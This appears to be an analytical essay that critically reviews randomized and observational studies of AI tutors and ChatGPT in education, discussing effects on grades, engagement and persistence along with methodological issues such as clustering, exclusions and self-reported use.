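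The randomized comparison between classes avoids these problems. Students in classes with the tutor viewed fewer course pages (by 0.37 standard deviations) and were active on the course platform on fewer days (by 0.51 standard deviations). Some of this may be harmless, since a student can ask the tutor for a deadline instead of looking it up. Recorded participation was also lower, which is harder to dismiss because that measure includes discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments.

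Randomizing instructors makes the results less certain than 2,379 students would suggest. Students in a class share a teacher, a timetable and a grading standard, so their grades tend to move together. There were about 79 students per instructor. If a tenth of the variation in grades came from differences between instructors, the trial would be about as informative as one that randomized 270 students individually:

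2,379 ÷ (1 + 78 × 0.1) ≈ 270

Comparing instructors who teach the same course removes some of these differences, but a few strict graders in the AI arm could still have affected the result.

Bartanen (2026) calls the study important, although he questions its main conclusion in his title, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* He argues that trials like this are needed because instructors' own choices about AI depend on who they are, where they work and what they teach.

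### When non-users are affected too

According to the headline of a commentary by the pseudonymous writer L O L G O P (2026), *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, grades fell even among students who did not use the tutor. A headline is weak evidence. The result would also be hard to establish, because nobody can observe which students in classes without the tutor would have ignored it.

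Still, the design makes such an effect quite possible. Instructors could see what kinds of questions students asked the tutor and change their teaching in response. If half of a class stops posting in the discussion forum, the other students have less to read and fewer people to answer their questions. An instructor who expects the tutor to answer routine questions may also give less help to everyone.

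Researchers then cannot find the effect on users by dividing the average effect by the share who used the tutor. That calculation relies on the exclusion restriction, which fails if access also affects students who don't use the tutor. Suppose that half of the students use the tutor, that their grades fall by 0.4 standard deviations, and that non-users' grades fall by 0.2. The average fall is 0.3, and dividing it by 0.5 gives 0.6, which is too large because it counts the harm to non-users as an effect of the users' own use. The average fall of 0.3 is still a valid estimate of what happens when a course adds the tutor, which is what the university wants to know.

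Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied an AI math tutor called Goblins with 6,000 middle school students in Arizona. Barshay reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But students were not randomly assigned to use the tutor, so the difference may reflect their motivation. Teachers were encouraged to assign the tutor to struggling students, which could have made heavier use look less helpful than it was. The Arizona and Maryland results therefore don't show which tutor is better.

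### Giving up after the AI is gone

Grades reflect both what students learned and how much help they had. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, separated the two by taking the AI away in three experiments with a total of 1,222 online participants. People in the AI arm worked on a series of problems with an assistant based on GPT-5. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay.

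| Experiment | Solved without AI: AI arm and control arm | Skipped: AI arm and control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment (P = 0.24).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. After randomization, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI arm could reach 3 by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 3% of the AI arm and 26% of the control arm, so the remaining control group was probably better at fractions than the remaining AI group. In the extreme case where none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, both full arms would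 have solved about 55%, and the difference would disappear.

Liu, Christian and colleagues fixed this problem in the second experiment by giving everyone a short pretest without help and basing exclusions on that instead. They removed similar shares of the two arms (12% and 13%), and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. The second experiment is the best evidence for the effect on fractions.

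The control arm also got more practice, because its members had to work out every problem themselves. The AI arm may have done worse because it missed that practice, not because using AI did any harm. The higher skip rates suggest that motivation fell as well, but people may also have skipped problems because they didn't know how to solve them or were annoyed at losing a helpful tool without warning. The researchers tested people immediately, so the effect might fade within hours. Adding a group that did something unrelated before the final problems would show how much of the gap comes from missed practice.

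### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI arm reported how they had mainly used the assistant. The table compares them with the control arm. The pretest scores are calculated from the changes the paper reports, so they may be off by a point.

| Group | People | Solved in pretest | Solved in final test | Skipped in final test |
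|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| Control arm | 277 | 76% | 77% | 7% |

Participants who asked the assistant for answers did worst. The researchers conclude that the loss of persistence was concentrated in this group, but caution that the comparison may not be causal, because people chose how to use the assistant. They argue that the groups started out similar, since their pretest scores did not differ significantly.

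Similar pretest scores are not enough to show that two groups were alike. The people who did not use the AI had about the same pretest scores as the control arm, and neither group had help from AI. Yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 points higher, a difference that chance would not easily explain. They were probably more determined or better at hard fractions, which the pretest's three easy questions did not detect. The same pretest could have missed a difference between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. For example, someone who wants to finish a paid survey quickly may ask for answers while the AI is there and skip problems once it is gone.

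Because everyone worked alone, it is reasonable to assume, unlike in the Maryland trial, that access did not affect people who ignored the assistant. Dividing the 6-point loss by the 88% who used the assistant gives a loss of about 7 points among users. They solved 68% of the final problems, so they would have solved about 75% without AI. But that 75% is an average across people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, and nobody knows what each group would have solved. If people who asked for answers would have solved 72% and people who asked for hints 83%, both groups lost 7 points and the way they used the AI made no difference. If both groups would have solved 75%, asking for answers lowered scores by 10 points and asking for hints did not lower them.

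The groups also depend on what people reported after the final test, and people who had just struggled might have remembered their use differently. The researchers used chat logs to check the people who reported no use and found that 84% of them had sent no messages. Sorting everyone by what they typed would be an improvement, but randomly assigning half of the participants an assistant that offers only hints would be a better test.

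### Training students as well as giving them AI

*Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Bocconi University and OpenAI, randomized training in causal reasoning across 13 classes with 1,053 first-year students. Each class got access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o), a short training game, both or neither. The game taught students to explain why a cause leads to an effect and to state what would prove them wrong. Students then had 45 minutes to recommend ways for a university shop to sell more merchandise to former students. Trained raters scored the recommendations from 1 to 5.

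ChatGPT raised the score by 0.86 points from an estimated 2.09 in the control group. The training had no effect on the score or a slightly negative one, and students with ChatGPT did not clearly gain more from having been trained. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes ChatGPT and the training as complementary, which is fair for some features of the writing but not for the score. The training made students' ideas more varied, and trained students with ChatGPT wrote the most coherent arguments.

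Classes were randomly assigned to the training, so the trial can test whether teaching people to reason raises their gain from AI. The training clearly changed how students wrote, with or without ChatGPT, but did not change how much ChatGPT raised their scores. This may be partly because raters rewarded recommendations with more ideas but marked down unconventional ones. The trial also divided only 13 classes among four conditions, so differences between classes are an even greater concern than in Maryland.

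The researchers estimate that the number of ideas and the coherence of the argument explain about half of ChatGPT's effect. This estimate comes from a mediation analysis and has the usual weakness that nobody randomized those features. It is also somewhat circular, because the raters judged the same texts that the researchers used to measure coherence.

The main results come from what students wrote, but their use of ChatGPT was self-reported. Of the students with access to ChatGPT, 90.5% said they had followed the instructions (88% of those without the training and 92% of those with it). These figures don't distinguish a student who pasted in the case and copied the answer from one who worked out a causal argument and asked ChatGPT to improve it. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that trained students kept using their new skill instead of leaving the task to the model, but acknowledge that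 their design doesn't show how students reached their answers. Chat transcripts could help. If trained students put causal arguments into their prompts, the reasoning was probably their own. If they only asked ChatGPT to include a mechanism and a way to test it, the training may have taught them what to request.
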